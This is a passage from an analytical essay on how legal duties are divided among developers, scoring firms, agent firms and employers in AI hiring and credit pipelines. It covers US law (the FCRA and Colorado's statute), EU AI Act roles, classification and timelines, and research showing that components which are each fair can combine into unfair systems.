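The hiring contract works only if the employer can get the scoring firm to sign it. A national retailer might, but a dentist looking for a receptionist will probably have to accept the firm's standard terms. Epstein Becker Green warns employers about vendor agreements that limit the vendor's liability to the subscription fee and disclaim any promise that the product complies with the law. Under such an agreement, a dentist who pays €600 a year and loses a €20,000 discrimination claim because of the scores could recover at most €600 from the vendor. She would bear nearly all of the cost even though the duties were divided on paper.

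Lawmakers can fix this by writing the essential terms themselves, as Congress did with the FCRA's certificates. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. Colorado's rules, like the FCRA's, don't depend on bargaining power, but they let a developer withhold information to protect trade secrets if it tells the deployer it is doing so. The deployer has to pass on some details only if the developer supplied them. The applicant could therefore get an explanation that omits what only the developer knows, much like the one Dun & Bradstreet gave the Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract.

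A mandatory term also helps only if vendors accept that the law applies to them. If the allegations against Eightfold are true, applicants to employers as large as Microsoft and PayPal went without FCRA protections because the vendor didn't consider itself a consumer reporting agency. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring scoring firms to register, since a list of firms would be much easier to check than the contracts of all their customers.

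### Updates that nobody announces

A supplier can undermine a sound division of duties by changing its product without telling anyone. Suppose an update lowers every hiring score by three points but leaves the ranking the same. A test of how well the model ranks applicants would find no change. But if scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, an employer with a fixed threshold of 60 would go from passing 50% of applicants to passing 38%. The supplier might regard the update as a minor adjustment of the scale.

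The US credit agency Equifax sent lenders wrong credit scores for three weeks in 2022 because of a coding error, and later agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. A duty to announce updates wouldn't have prevented the error, because a company can't announce an error it doesn't know about. Colorado's duty has the same limit, since it covers only updates that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, are likely to affect the results materially. It also allows a "reasonable time" for notice, so the notice may arrive after the first rejections.

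An employer could protect itself better by keeping 200 invented CVs, having the model score them every morning, and stopping the agent if any score has moved. This would catch the three-point drop on the first day, even if the scoring firm hadn't announced it. If the model doesn't always give the same CV the same score, the employer would have to allow for normal variation. Lenders couldn't have used this check on Equifax, because a credit agency scores real people from its own files. In credit scoring, the duty to test therefore has to stay with the agency.

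The general-purpose model that the agent runs on can change too, and its developer may not know that anyone uses it to reject applicants. Colorado exempts the maker of a component if the maker has no actual knowledge that the component is part of a covered system. That seems fair to the developer, but it leaves the agent firm to detect changes to the model.

### Outside the assumptions

An assume-guarantee contract gives no protection once its assumption fails. If a hospital uses the ranking model to choose nurses, the scoring firm's 10% promise doesn't apply, and nothing the model does would breach the contract. A scoring firm can exploit this by writing narrow assumptions. For example, a firm that promises accurate scores only for applicants identical to those in its test data has promised almost nothing.

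Colorado's law is open to the same tactic, because a developer must make disclosures only for uses that it marketed, configured, contracted or licensed. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that the new law limits developers' liability in a similar way. Developers therefore have good reason to state few uses. A developer could sell a "career insights" score without ever describing it as a hiring tool, and leave employers to find that use themselves.

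The FCRA handles this better in two respects. Its definition of a consumer report includes information "expected" to be used for a listed purpose, so the product's label alone doesn't determine whether it qualifies. It also requires reporting agencies to take reasonable steps to verify what their customers want the reports for. A similar rule for scoring models would require the scoring firm to ask what each customer's agent does with the scores, and to stop supplying any customer it finds using them outside the tested range. The firm can often learn part of this from the model's inputs. If a model tested on office workers starts to receive nursing CVs, for example, the firm can detect the change without access to the hospital's systems.

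The contract should also specify what happens when an assumption fails during use, since the person affected can't wait for the companies to settle whose fault it was. In the hiring example, an application from outside the tested population goes to a recruiter. But the scoring firm can return "unable to score" only for cases it has learned to recognise, and a CV that looks ordinary may still come from someone unlike anyone in the test data. The contract would then appear to be working, and probably only the employer's random interviews would reveal the error.

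## How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act contains parts of all four positions. The provider of a high-risk AI system must design, test and document it, while the deployer must use it properly and monitor the results. Providers and their component suppliers must agree in writing on what information and access the suppliers will give. The European Commission wants to treat connected systems as one when deciding whether they are high-risk.

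Most AI systems are not high-risk. The label covers certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems whose providers intend them for a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes recruitment and credit scoring, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Annex III makes an exception for fraud detection and doesn't mention content moderation. A fraud model and the agent that blocks cards based on its scores would therefore mostly fall outside these rules, as they probably do in Colorado.

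### Three roles

The developer of a general-purpose model has duties whatever its customers build. Under Article 53 it must write technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give firms that build the model into their products enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke unwanted behaviour, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

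In the hiring pipeline, the agent firm can demand the developer's documentation because it builds the model into its product, but the employer can't because it only buys the product. None of these duties requires the developer to test how its model treats job applicants.

The provider of a high-risk system has the heaviest duties, which Article 16 lists. Before it sells the ranking model, the scoring firm must assess the risks, check the training data for bias, measure accuracy, set up a quality management system and write instructions for use. The instructions must state how accurate the model is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. (This is close to a table of pass rates, but the Act does not require the rates at each threshold.) The firm then declares that its model conforms to the Act. For hiring systems, it assesses conformity itself, without an outside auditor.

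A provider's risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems. A scoring firm that issues provisional scores should therefore ask what happens if a customer's agent treats them as final. Article 72 also requires providers to monitor their systems after launch and, where relevant, to analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. These provisions give integration audits some legal basis, but they leave the method to the provider.

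Under Article 26, the employer, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. It must monitor the system, report risks to the provider and the authorities, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right. After the SCHUFA judgment, the applicant may be able to ask the scoring firm for an explanation as well. The Act does not require the provider or the deployer to compensate anyone, and compensation is governed by the Product Liability Directive and national law.

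### Logs and human oversight

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to automatically record events that help people notice new risks or substantial changes to the system. Under the current text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. It must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An applicant who begins to suspect discrimination after a year might therefore find a full account of the model's design but no record of their own score.

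Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But the Act doesn't require the scoring firm's logs and the agent firm's logs to share an identifier.

The Act also splits human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its outputs, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

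Each firm could fulfil its own duties and oversight could still be ineffective. If the agent sends a rejection two minutes after the score arrives, even a recruiter with full authority to override it has too little time to do so. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every rejection, but an agent this fast would need some other safeguard, such as a day's delay before rejections go out or an easy way to reopen applications.

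### When the duties begin

The duties for hiring systems don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. They said that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

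The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the rules on Annex III systems, including hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for the rules on AI in regulated products. Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, so the developer of the general-purpose model has duties under the Act that the scoring firm and the employer don't yet have, although the developer knows the least about the applicants.

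The extra time was supposed to allow the standards to be finished. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and officially published, is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, published in October 2026, covers quality management, which is how a firm organises its work, so it won't set an acceptable error rate for a scoring firm. The other standards are still in development.

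The European Commission notes that the Act covers high-risk systems put on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A scoring firm with private customers might therefore put off its new duties by leaving an old model unchanged, which could discourage it from fixing a biased one.

### Which parts of a pipeline are high-risk

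A system intended for hiring can still avoid the high-risk label. Article 6(3) exempts a system that meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

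The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret these four conditions narrowly, because the exemption is for systems that don't materially influence a decision. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify as performing a narrow procedural task, but software that scores or ranks them can't. Giving an official the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, but recommending an outcome in a particular case isn't.

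The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for an exemption, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Unlike New York's regulator, EU regulators will at least have a list of systems whose providers claimed an exemption.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. This makes sense, since the exemption is for systems that leave the judgement to someone else, and a profile is itself a judgement about a person. The Act defines profiling as the GDPR does, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work or their reliability. A model that ranks applicants by their suitability for a job profiles all of them, so the scoring firm can't use the exemption.

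A hiring tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The Commission gives the example of a background-check tool that labels applicants low, medium or high risk. A human formally reviews the files, but in practice the labels heavily influence who advances, so the tool is high-risk under the Act. A provider can't gain the exemption from high-risk status merely by requiring human involvement.

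The profiling rule is less help with the acting agent. An agent that only compares a score with a threshold of 60 arguably evaluates nobody, and its maker could call the comparison a narrow procedural task. Under the Commission's draft, however, the Commission would classify several AI systems as a single system where they have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about an individual. An exemption that could cover one part alone would then no longer apply. The draft extends this to agents that work through linked actions, provided those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

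As an exception to the rule, a procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. (American courts also ask whether steps are separable, but to decide what a plaintiff must prove.) The table applies the draft to parts of a hiring pipeline. The CV database, the scheduler and the acknowledgement emails are the Commission's own examples of exempt systems.

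| Part | Sold on its own | Connected to the rest of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Software that organises CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | High-risk if it feeds the ranking model |
| Ranking model | High-risk | High-risk |
| Agent that applies the threshold | Arguably exempt | High-risk |
| Agent that only emails a "pass" or "fail" it receives | Arguably exempt | Arguably still exempt |
| Interview scheduler | Exempt | Exempt, unless it can lower the threshold to fill empty slots |
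| Software that acknowledges applications | Exempt | Exempt |

The two agent rows differ only in whether the scoring model or the agent applies the threshold. If the scoring model applies it, the agent only delivers a result. That seems acceptable, because the scoring firm is then responsible for the threshold as part of its own high-risk system. It would be a problem if each firm's documents assigned the threshold to the other.

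The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means. They also cover only whether a system is high-risk, so the Commission can classify a pipeline as one system without deciding which company is its provider. It has promised separate guidelines on that question. Neither document seems to be final. The consultation on the classification guidelines ended on 23 July 2026, and the Commission still called them a draft on its website in late October. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of the year.

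### The agent firm sells the whole pipeline

The Act is easiest to apply when one company sells the complete product. If the agent firm licenses the ranking model, builds it into its own software and sells the package under its own name, the agent firm is the provider of the pipeline and the employer is the deployer. The agent firm must assess the whole package before selling it, so it has a chance to discover that its agent rejects people on provisional scores.

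Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with anyone who supplies a component, model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. For the ranking model, the agreement could require the scoring firm to provide test results by group, a way to run invented CVs through the model, and notice of updates. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

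This is, in outline, the hiring contract from the previous section. The law requires the firms to sign one but leaves most of the terms to them, so a large scoring firm could still offer a small agent firm very little. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaches by providers and deployers, among others, but not for a supplier's breach of Article 25(4). National law would have to set any penalty for that.

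Article 25(4) exempts tools and components offered to the public under a free and open-source licence. A programmer who publishes a free CV parser doesn't have to sign agreements with every firm that downloads it. Without the exemption, many such tools would probably disappear from the EU, or their makers would forbid their use in hiring.

The exception doesn't cover general-purpose models, even open-source ones, so the agent firm might need a written agreement with a developer who has put a model on a public website and doesn't know who uses it. The Act doesn't explain how that would work, and Article 53 releases the developers of open-source models from most of its documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. In practice the agent firm would have to do its own testing, which can be more thorough with a model it can download than with one it rents.

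### The employer joins two products

If the employer buys the ranking model from one firm and the agent from another, and connects them, the scoring firm is the provider of a high-risk system. Under the Commission's draft, the agent firm is also the provider of a high-risk system if its agent applies the threshold. The employer is the deployer of both systems and may also be the provider of the combined system.

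Under Article 25(1), another company becomes a provider in three situations. A consultancy that puts its own name on the ranking model becomes its provider, although the two companies can divide the work differently by contract. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

For this employer, the most likely of these is a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's assessed purpose. If the scoring firm assessed its model for use with automatic rejections, connecting an agent that makes them isn't a substantial modification. But if the firm assumed that a recruiter would read every CV, such an agent removes the human oversight on which the assessment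 relied, and the employer would probably become the provider. The employer might also qualify more directly, by having developed a new system and put it into service for its own use.

If the employer is only a deployer, it isn't clear that anyone has to test the combination before it goes live. Each vendor has assessed its own product, and the employer only has to monitor the results. The provisional-score problem would probably come to light only after the agent had rejected qualified people. If the employer is a provider, it has to assess the whole pipeline before it goes live.

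The second reading protects applicants better, but a dentist hiring a receptionist can't realistically run a quality management system for her recruitment software, even with the Act's allowances for small firms. She would be wiser to buy a finished package. That may be a good result, because it moves the job of combining products to companies that can test them together.

When a company becomes a provider under Article 25(1), the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate with the new provider. The text as amended in 2026 specifies that this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Many banks that struggle to get information from their vendors would welcome such a right.

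However, Article 25(4) probably does not apply between the two vendors, because neither supplies the other. As under Colorado's law, the employer would have to notice on its own that the vendors' documents conflict.

### A general-purpose agent finds its own scoring service

In the third case, the employer asks a general-purpose agent to arrange ten interviews by Friday. The agent finds a scoring service online, sends it the CVs and rejects the applicants with the lowest scores. The law firm CMS points out that the Act doesn't mention agentic AI, but that its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include such systems.

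Whether the agent is high-risk depends first on how its provider describes it. If the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission's draft would treat hiring as one of its intended purposes. Terms of service that forbid using the agent for hiring wouldn't be enough if the advertisements show it screening CVs.

If the provider clearly excludes hiring everywhere, an employer who uses the agent for hiring anyway changes its purpose and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider doesn't have to hand over its documentation, because the duty to cooperate doesn't apply to a company that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The employer would therefore have the least information despite having the most duties. Article 25(4) might still require a written agreement, since it also covers suppliers of AI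 systems, but the Act doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together.

The scoring service raises a similar problem. If its maker sells it for recruitment, the maker already has a provider's duties, and the employer can at least obtain instructions. If it is a general service for comparing texts, the employer needs an agreement with a supplier it has never heard of. The agent may have accepted that supplier's standard terms without anyone at the employer reading them.

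The question is harder still if the employer only asks the agent to organise the applications, and the agent decides on its own to score them. Classification and the single-system rule both depend on intended purpose, so the employer could argue that nobody intended the agent to evaluate anyone. A regulator could answer that the employer put the agent to work on recruitment and let its rejections stand. The GDPR might protect the applicant more reliably, because the test in SCHUFA concerns how far a decision actually relied on a score. To avoid this argument, an employer can restrict the agent to services the employer has approved in advance.

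### Who answers for a customer's combination

The software industry's main complaint is that the Commission's draft makes suppliers responsible for what their customers build. In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), BSA, a software trade association, objects that a low-risk product would become high-risk because another company built it into a hiring tool. The product's maker might not know about or control that decision. BSA wants only the company that made the change to be accountable as the provider, and argues that Article 25 already identifies that company.

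BSA is right that the draft's approach doesn't work, as the CV database in the table shows. Its provider sells it for recruitment and claims an exemption. One customer's recruiters search it by hand, and another customer connects it to a ranking model. Under the draft, the product would apparently lose its exemption in the second case. But the provider has to classify the product before selling it, when it can't know how each customer will use it.

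The complaint is weaker for products unrelated to hiring. The Commission also writes that a system can be high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a listed use, so a translation tool sold for holidaymakers wouldn't become high-risk just because an employer ran CVs through it. BSA also overstates what the draft would require of general-purpose systems. It argues that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use, but the draft asks providers to exclude such uses clearly and consistently in their documents and marketing.

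The single-system rule is also useful because it stops companies from splitting a system artificially to avoid the high-risk label. A lawyer quoted on the website of the law firm Pinsent Masons welcomed it for that reason. Without the rule, a vendor could sell a hiring pipeline as five small tools and claim that several of them only performed procedural tasks.

The Commission could keep that protection and still meet most of BSA's objection by classifying the combination as high-risk, making whoever assembled it the provider, and requiring makers of minor components only to supply information under Article 25(4). Companies that designed their parts to work together would count as joint assemblers, so they could not avoid the provider's duties by splitting a product between them. But the assembler is often the employer, so this would work only if Article 25(4) gave employers enough power to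 obtain information from reluctant suppliers.

### Roles and information in longer chains

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, also describes real supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's roles suggest. The appliedAI Institute gives the example of a recruitment platform with a core from one vendor, specialised modules from others, and a language-model plug-in that the employer built itself. Some features might be low-risk on their own, although the platform as a whole is probably high-risk.

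Adding more roles wouldn't necessarily help. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates fine-tuners and integrators from the developers of general-purpose models and from deployers. That describes the chain better, but the employer with the plug-in would be both an integrator and a deployer. The Act already allows for this, because it assigns roles for each system and one company can hold several, but the employer may need a lawyer to find out which ones it holds. The appliedAI Institute advises companies to document where they draw the boundaries of each system and to check that their contracts allocate the duties clearly. This is sensible, but two companies could each document a boundary that excludes the same threshold.

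Information moves along some parts of the chain better than others. Providers must give deployers instructions, and deployers must report risks back. If the provider then has reason to think that its model breaks the Act's rules, it must correct, withdraw or disable the model and inform its deployers. One hospital's complaint about badly scored nurses could therefore help every other hospital that uses the model, which would otherwise have to discover the fault itself.

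Information flows worse between companies with no direct relationship. The agent firm may never hear about the nurses if it neither buys nor uses the ranking model, and the developer of the general-purpose model is even further removed. Article 25 protects trade secrets even where it requires cooperation, but unlike *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it doesn't give a regulator or court the role of deciding what must be disclosed. A similar rule for suppliers would help, especially where employers can't threaten to buy elsewhere.

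### Agents that change after their assessment

The Act relies heavily on assessing systems before they go on sale, but an agent may later find a new tool or interact with another company's agent. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes an episode in which algorithms temporarily wiped nearly $1 trillion off the stock market within minutes, although no individual system had malfunctioned. A conformity assessment of each system might have found nothing wrong.

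The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The provider of a system that continues to learn can avoid this by specifying the expected changes in advance and assessing them with the original system. The agent firm could do something similar by listing five CV-checking services that its agent may use and testing the pipeline with each. If the agent then called a sixth, the call should appear in the logs, and the firm could stop the agent until it had tested that service too.

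This works if choosing a new service counts as a change to the system. The agent firm could argue that it doesn't, because the model, code and instructions haven't changed. Regulators could reasonably reply that the pipeline now contains a component nobody assessed. The promised guidelines on Article 25 would be a good place to settle this.

A firm might also avoid ever repeating the assessment by describing its agent broadly in the original documents. If they allow the agent to use "any suitable service", hardly any choice it makes is unforeseen. Regulators should therefore accept a broad permission only if the original tests support it, which for "any suitable service" would mean covering services that don't exist yet.

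## When tests of the parts can vouch for the whole

Most of the testing the AI Act requires covers one provider's system at a time. Whether those tests are also adequate for the whole pipeline depends partly on arithmetic.

Suppose 2,000 qualified people apply for jobs, and the scoring model passes 80% of them and wrongly fails the other 400. If the agent automatically rejects everyone who fails, the pipeline loses all 400. If recruiters read the failed applications and recover half of the qualified applicants, it loses 200. The scoring firm's own test shows the same 80% pass rate for qualified applicants in both cases.

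If *N* applicants are qualified, the model passes a share *s* of them, and a later review recovers a share *r* of those it failed, the pipeline loses *N*(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) qualified people. The scoring firm can measure *s*, but *r* depends on the employer. A pipeline with a worse model can therefore lose fewer qualified people. With 2,000 qualified applicants and a review that recovers half of those the model failed, a pipeline whose model passes 70% loses 300 people, while one whose model passes 80% loses 400 without the review. An employer that cut the review to pay for the better model would lose more qualified people.

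The scoring firm's test can still set a maximum loss if someone also shows that the agent never rejects an applicant who passed. In that case, the pipeline can't lose more than 400 qualified people. If the agent wrongly turns away 10% of the 1,600 who passed, the total could reach 560. The agent's behavior is fairly easy to check, for example by sending it 1,000 passing scores and counting the rejections.

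### Two stages that each pass the four-fifths rule

Fairness ratios multiply from one stage to the next. Suppose the scoring model passes 50% of group A and 42% of group B, a ratio of 0.84. The agent then runs an automated interview with everyone who passed, and again passes 50% of those interviewed from group A and 42% of those from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
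|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
| Pass the scoring model | 500 | 420 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Pass the interview | 250 | 176 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The pipeline fails the four-fifths rule even though each stage satisfies it. For a pipeline of two stages with equal ratios to reach 0.8, each stage would need a ratio of at least √0.8, about 0.89. With five such stages, each would need about 0.96. A regulator could set a component standard strict enough to ensure that the whole pipeline passes, but only if it knew the number of stages, and an agent may add a stage when it finds a new CV-checking service.

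The two ratios can be multiplied here because the interview's ratio covers only the people who reached the interview. A vendor testing its product alone would probably use a full range of applicants, and then the two test results would be much less useful for working out the final ratio. If both stages passed exactly the same people, the final ratio would stay at 0.84. If they passed the same people in group A, but in group B passing one stage had nothing to do with passing the other, 50% of group A and 17.6% of group B would get through. The final ratio would then be 0.35, although each vendor's own test would still give 0.84. To rule this out, someone has to run both products on the same applicants.

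A later stage can also make up for an earlier one, as Connecticut's promotions did for its exam in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

The four-fifths rule may be rescinded. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American employers have used for nearly 50 years. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the employment statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed rescinding them. The National Law Review reported that the agency had not yet issued a final rule, but that its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be liable for disparate impact, and experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact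 Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, advise them to keep analysing their results by group. Replacing the rule with another threshold below 1 would leave the same problem, because two ratios that just meet the threshold multiply to a number below it.

### Fair components, unfair combinations

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proved that the difficulty extends well beyond the four-fifths rule. The paper mostly uses a definition called individual fairness, under which similar people must have similar chances. Someone first has to define a distance *D*(*u*, *v*) between any two people for the task, such as the difference in their qualifications on a scale from 0 to 1. If a classifier accepts person *u* with probability *p*ᵤ, it is fair when |*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*) for every pair. Two equally qualified people must therefore have equal chances.

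One of Dwork and Ilvento's theorems concerns tasks that compete for the same person. Suppose a website has room for one advert, and a grocery firm outbids a recruiter whenever both want it. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the recruiter's job, and the recruiter bids for each of them half the time. The grocery firm bids for Ana 80% of the time and for Ben 20%, because Ana buys more groceries. Each advertiser is fair by the standards of its own task, but Ana sees the job advert with probability (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 10%, and Ben with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 40%. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks with non-trivial distances, some classifiers are fair separately but unfair in competition, whatever rule breaks the ties.

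Their simplest remedy is to choose a task at random and then run only that task's classifier. If the website offers the space to one of the two advertisers, chosen with equal odds, and never turns to the other, Ana and Ben both see the job advert 25% of the time. However, the space is empty more often. Ana would see some advert 65% of the time, down from 90%.

Unfairness can also come from the order in which people arrive. An agent with ten interview slots to fill might judge every applicant fairly, invite the first ten who pass, and never look at the rest. People with friends at the company tend to hear about vacancies first, which would give them an advantage that no test of the agent's individual judgements would detect. The agent can avoid this problem by waiting for all the applications and shuffling them before it starts. But Dwork and Ilvento proved that no method can guarantee a fair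 selection if the agent must decide as people arrive, doesn't know how many will come, and may receive them in the worst possible order. An agent that promises every applicant an answer within an hour is in a similar position. Real applications rarely arrive in the worst order, but the theorem still supports setting a closing date.

Applicants usually apply to several employers and may care most about getting at least one offer. Suppose two people's qualifications differ by 0.1, and each of two employers would hire the weaker one with probability 10% and the stronger one with probability 20%. Each employer is fair, because the gap in hiring chances is no larger than the gap in qualifications. But the chances of at least one offer are 1 − 0.9² = 19% and 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and that gap of 0.17 is too large. When offers are easier to get, the gap shrinks instead. With chances of 50% and 60% at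 each employer, the totals are 75% and 84%, a gap of 0.09. Dwork and Ilvento give a condition under which adding an employer preserves fairness, though few job markets meet it. If a set of employers is fair as a whole and gives everyone at least an even chance of an offer, it stays fair after adding another fair employer that also gives everyone at least an even chance.

Tests that compare group averages can also miss unfairness that appears only when a component is used in a pipeline. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of passing a test, while half of group A is certain to pass and the other half has a 50% chance. Both groups average 75%, so the test looks fair. If applicants take it twice and need to pass only once, 93.75% of group B and 87.5% of group A succeed. If they need to pass both times, group A does better, with 62.5% succeeding compared with 56.25% of group B.

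Dwork and Ilvento don't think the group measure deserves much trust in the version with one required pass, because it now shows unfairness even though everyone's chances of success have moved closer together. The measure can also miss real unfairness. In another of their examples, a recruiter notices that too few women see its job adverts and bids more for women in general. A seller of household goods still outbids it for new mothers, so they don't see the adverts, but the recruiter reaches enough other women to restore the overall gender balance. An end-to-end evaluation by gender would not detect this, and the recruiter may not be allowed to collect data on who is a parent.

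They conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system is not enough to judge the system either fair or unfair. A regulator who banned every component that looked unfair by itself would ban some that belong to fair systems.

### Repairing a recommender one component at a time

These theorems show that bad combinations exist, but not how common they are. In *Practical Compositional Fairness*, Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019) investigated this question at Google, using recommender systems that multiply several scores together. They begin with an invented bookshop that predicts how likely a reader is to click on a book and what rating the reader would then give it.

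| | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Each group has one book in the top two when the books are ranked by either score alone. The white authors take both top places when the books are ranked by the product of the two scores, because the books with two middling scores have higher products than the books with one high and one low score.

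Wang and colleagues then proved a condition under which this can't happen. They work with the logarithms of the scores, because multiplying scores is the same as adding their logarithms. If each component gives both groups the same median, and the distributions of the components and of their sums are all symmetric, the groups also have the same median after the scores are combined. Medians generally don't add up the way averages do, but in a symmetric distribution the median equals the average.

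In a simulation with two independent components, the gap in exposure between two groups started at 0.53, on a scale where 0 means equal exposure and 1 means one group gets all of it. Correcting both components almost eliminated the gap. In a second simulation, items in one group that got a high score from one component got a low score from the other. Correcting both components reduced the gap only from 0.54 to 0.25.

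The more useful test was on a large production recommender with one component that predicts clicks and two that predict satisfaction. The researchers took pairs of items, one from each group, and measured how often the system ranked the item the user clicked above the one the user didn't. This accuracy differed by 0.155 depending on which group the clicked item came from. In simulations, correcting any one component left a gap of between 0.07 and 0.13, and correcting all three reduced it to about 0.02. The researchers then separately retrained each component with a penalty for unfairness. Retraining only one left a gap of at least 0.067, and retraining all three reduced it to 0.013.

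This is good evidence that work on separate components can make a real system much fairer. But the researchers knew it had worked because they measured the final ranking. They attribute the success to correlations among most of the components' scores, which nobody could have found by testing each component alone. They also worked for the company that owned all three components. The simulation only replaces one component's scores with corrected ones and recalculates the result, so a scoring firm and an agent firm could copy the method, but they would have to share scores for the same people.

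Changing one component is sometimes enough to make a whole system fairer. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies systems that search for documents, rank them again with a model called a reranker, and pass the best ones to a language model that writes an answer. All the fairness improvements it reports come from changing the reranker. It argues for leaving the search stage alone because no later stage can recover a document the search missed. Similarly, a hiring agent can reorder the applicants it receives, but it can't interview someone the scoring model has already removed.

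### When one firm builds on another's model

An agent firm that receives only scores at least knows what it has been given. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied a closer connection, in which one firm fine-tunes another's model. They used photographs of land birds and water birds, most of which appear against a matching background. A good model should recognise the bird without relying on the background, which stood in for an attribute such as race or sex. They trained base models with stronger or weaker penalties for unfairness between backgrounds, then fine-tuned these with further penalties, producing over 10,000 models in all.

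Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness, so certifying the base model wouldn't establish that the product built on it was fair. But the base model still limited what fine-tuning could achieve. The stronger the base model's fairness penalty, the more accuracy the fine-tuned models lost in becoming fair. The definition of fairness used to train the base model also mattered more than the one used in fine-tuning. In the paper's mathematical model, this happens because the downstream firm can only reweight the features produced by the upstream firm's training.

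Hopkins and colleagues stress that they are not arguing against fairness upstream, since leaving it out is also a choice with consequences. Their experiment used one set of bird photographs and one fairly small type of network, so the size of the effect may be quite different for CVs. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a downstream firm can always correct an upstream choice without a trade-off.

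They also examined whether firms can explain a whole pipeline by combining explanations of its parts. In their setup, each firm estimates how much its own output changes when an input changes slightly and passes that estimate on. The last firm multiplies the estimates together. If three firms in a row each overstate the effect by 10%, the final explanation overstates it by 33%. The researchers proved that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

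In simulations with small neural networks, explanations assembled this way pointed in a different direction from those computed with access to the whole chain, and the mismatch grew as the chain got longer. A person who followed the assembled explanation would have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision. For the kind of explanation the court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, running altered inputs through the whole pipeline would be safer. Hopkins and colleagues warn that this typically takes hundreds or thousands of queries to each model, which could be expensive if another company charges for them.

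### Two checks on the same case

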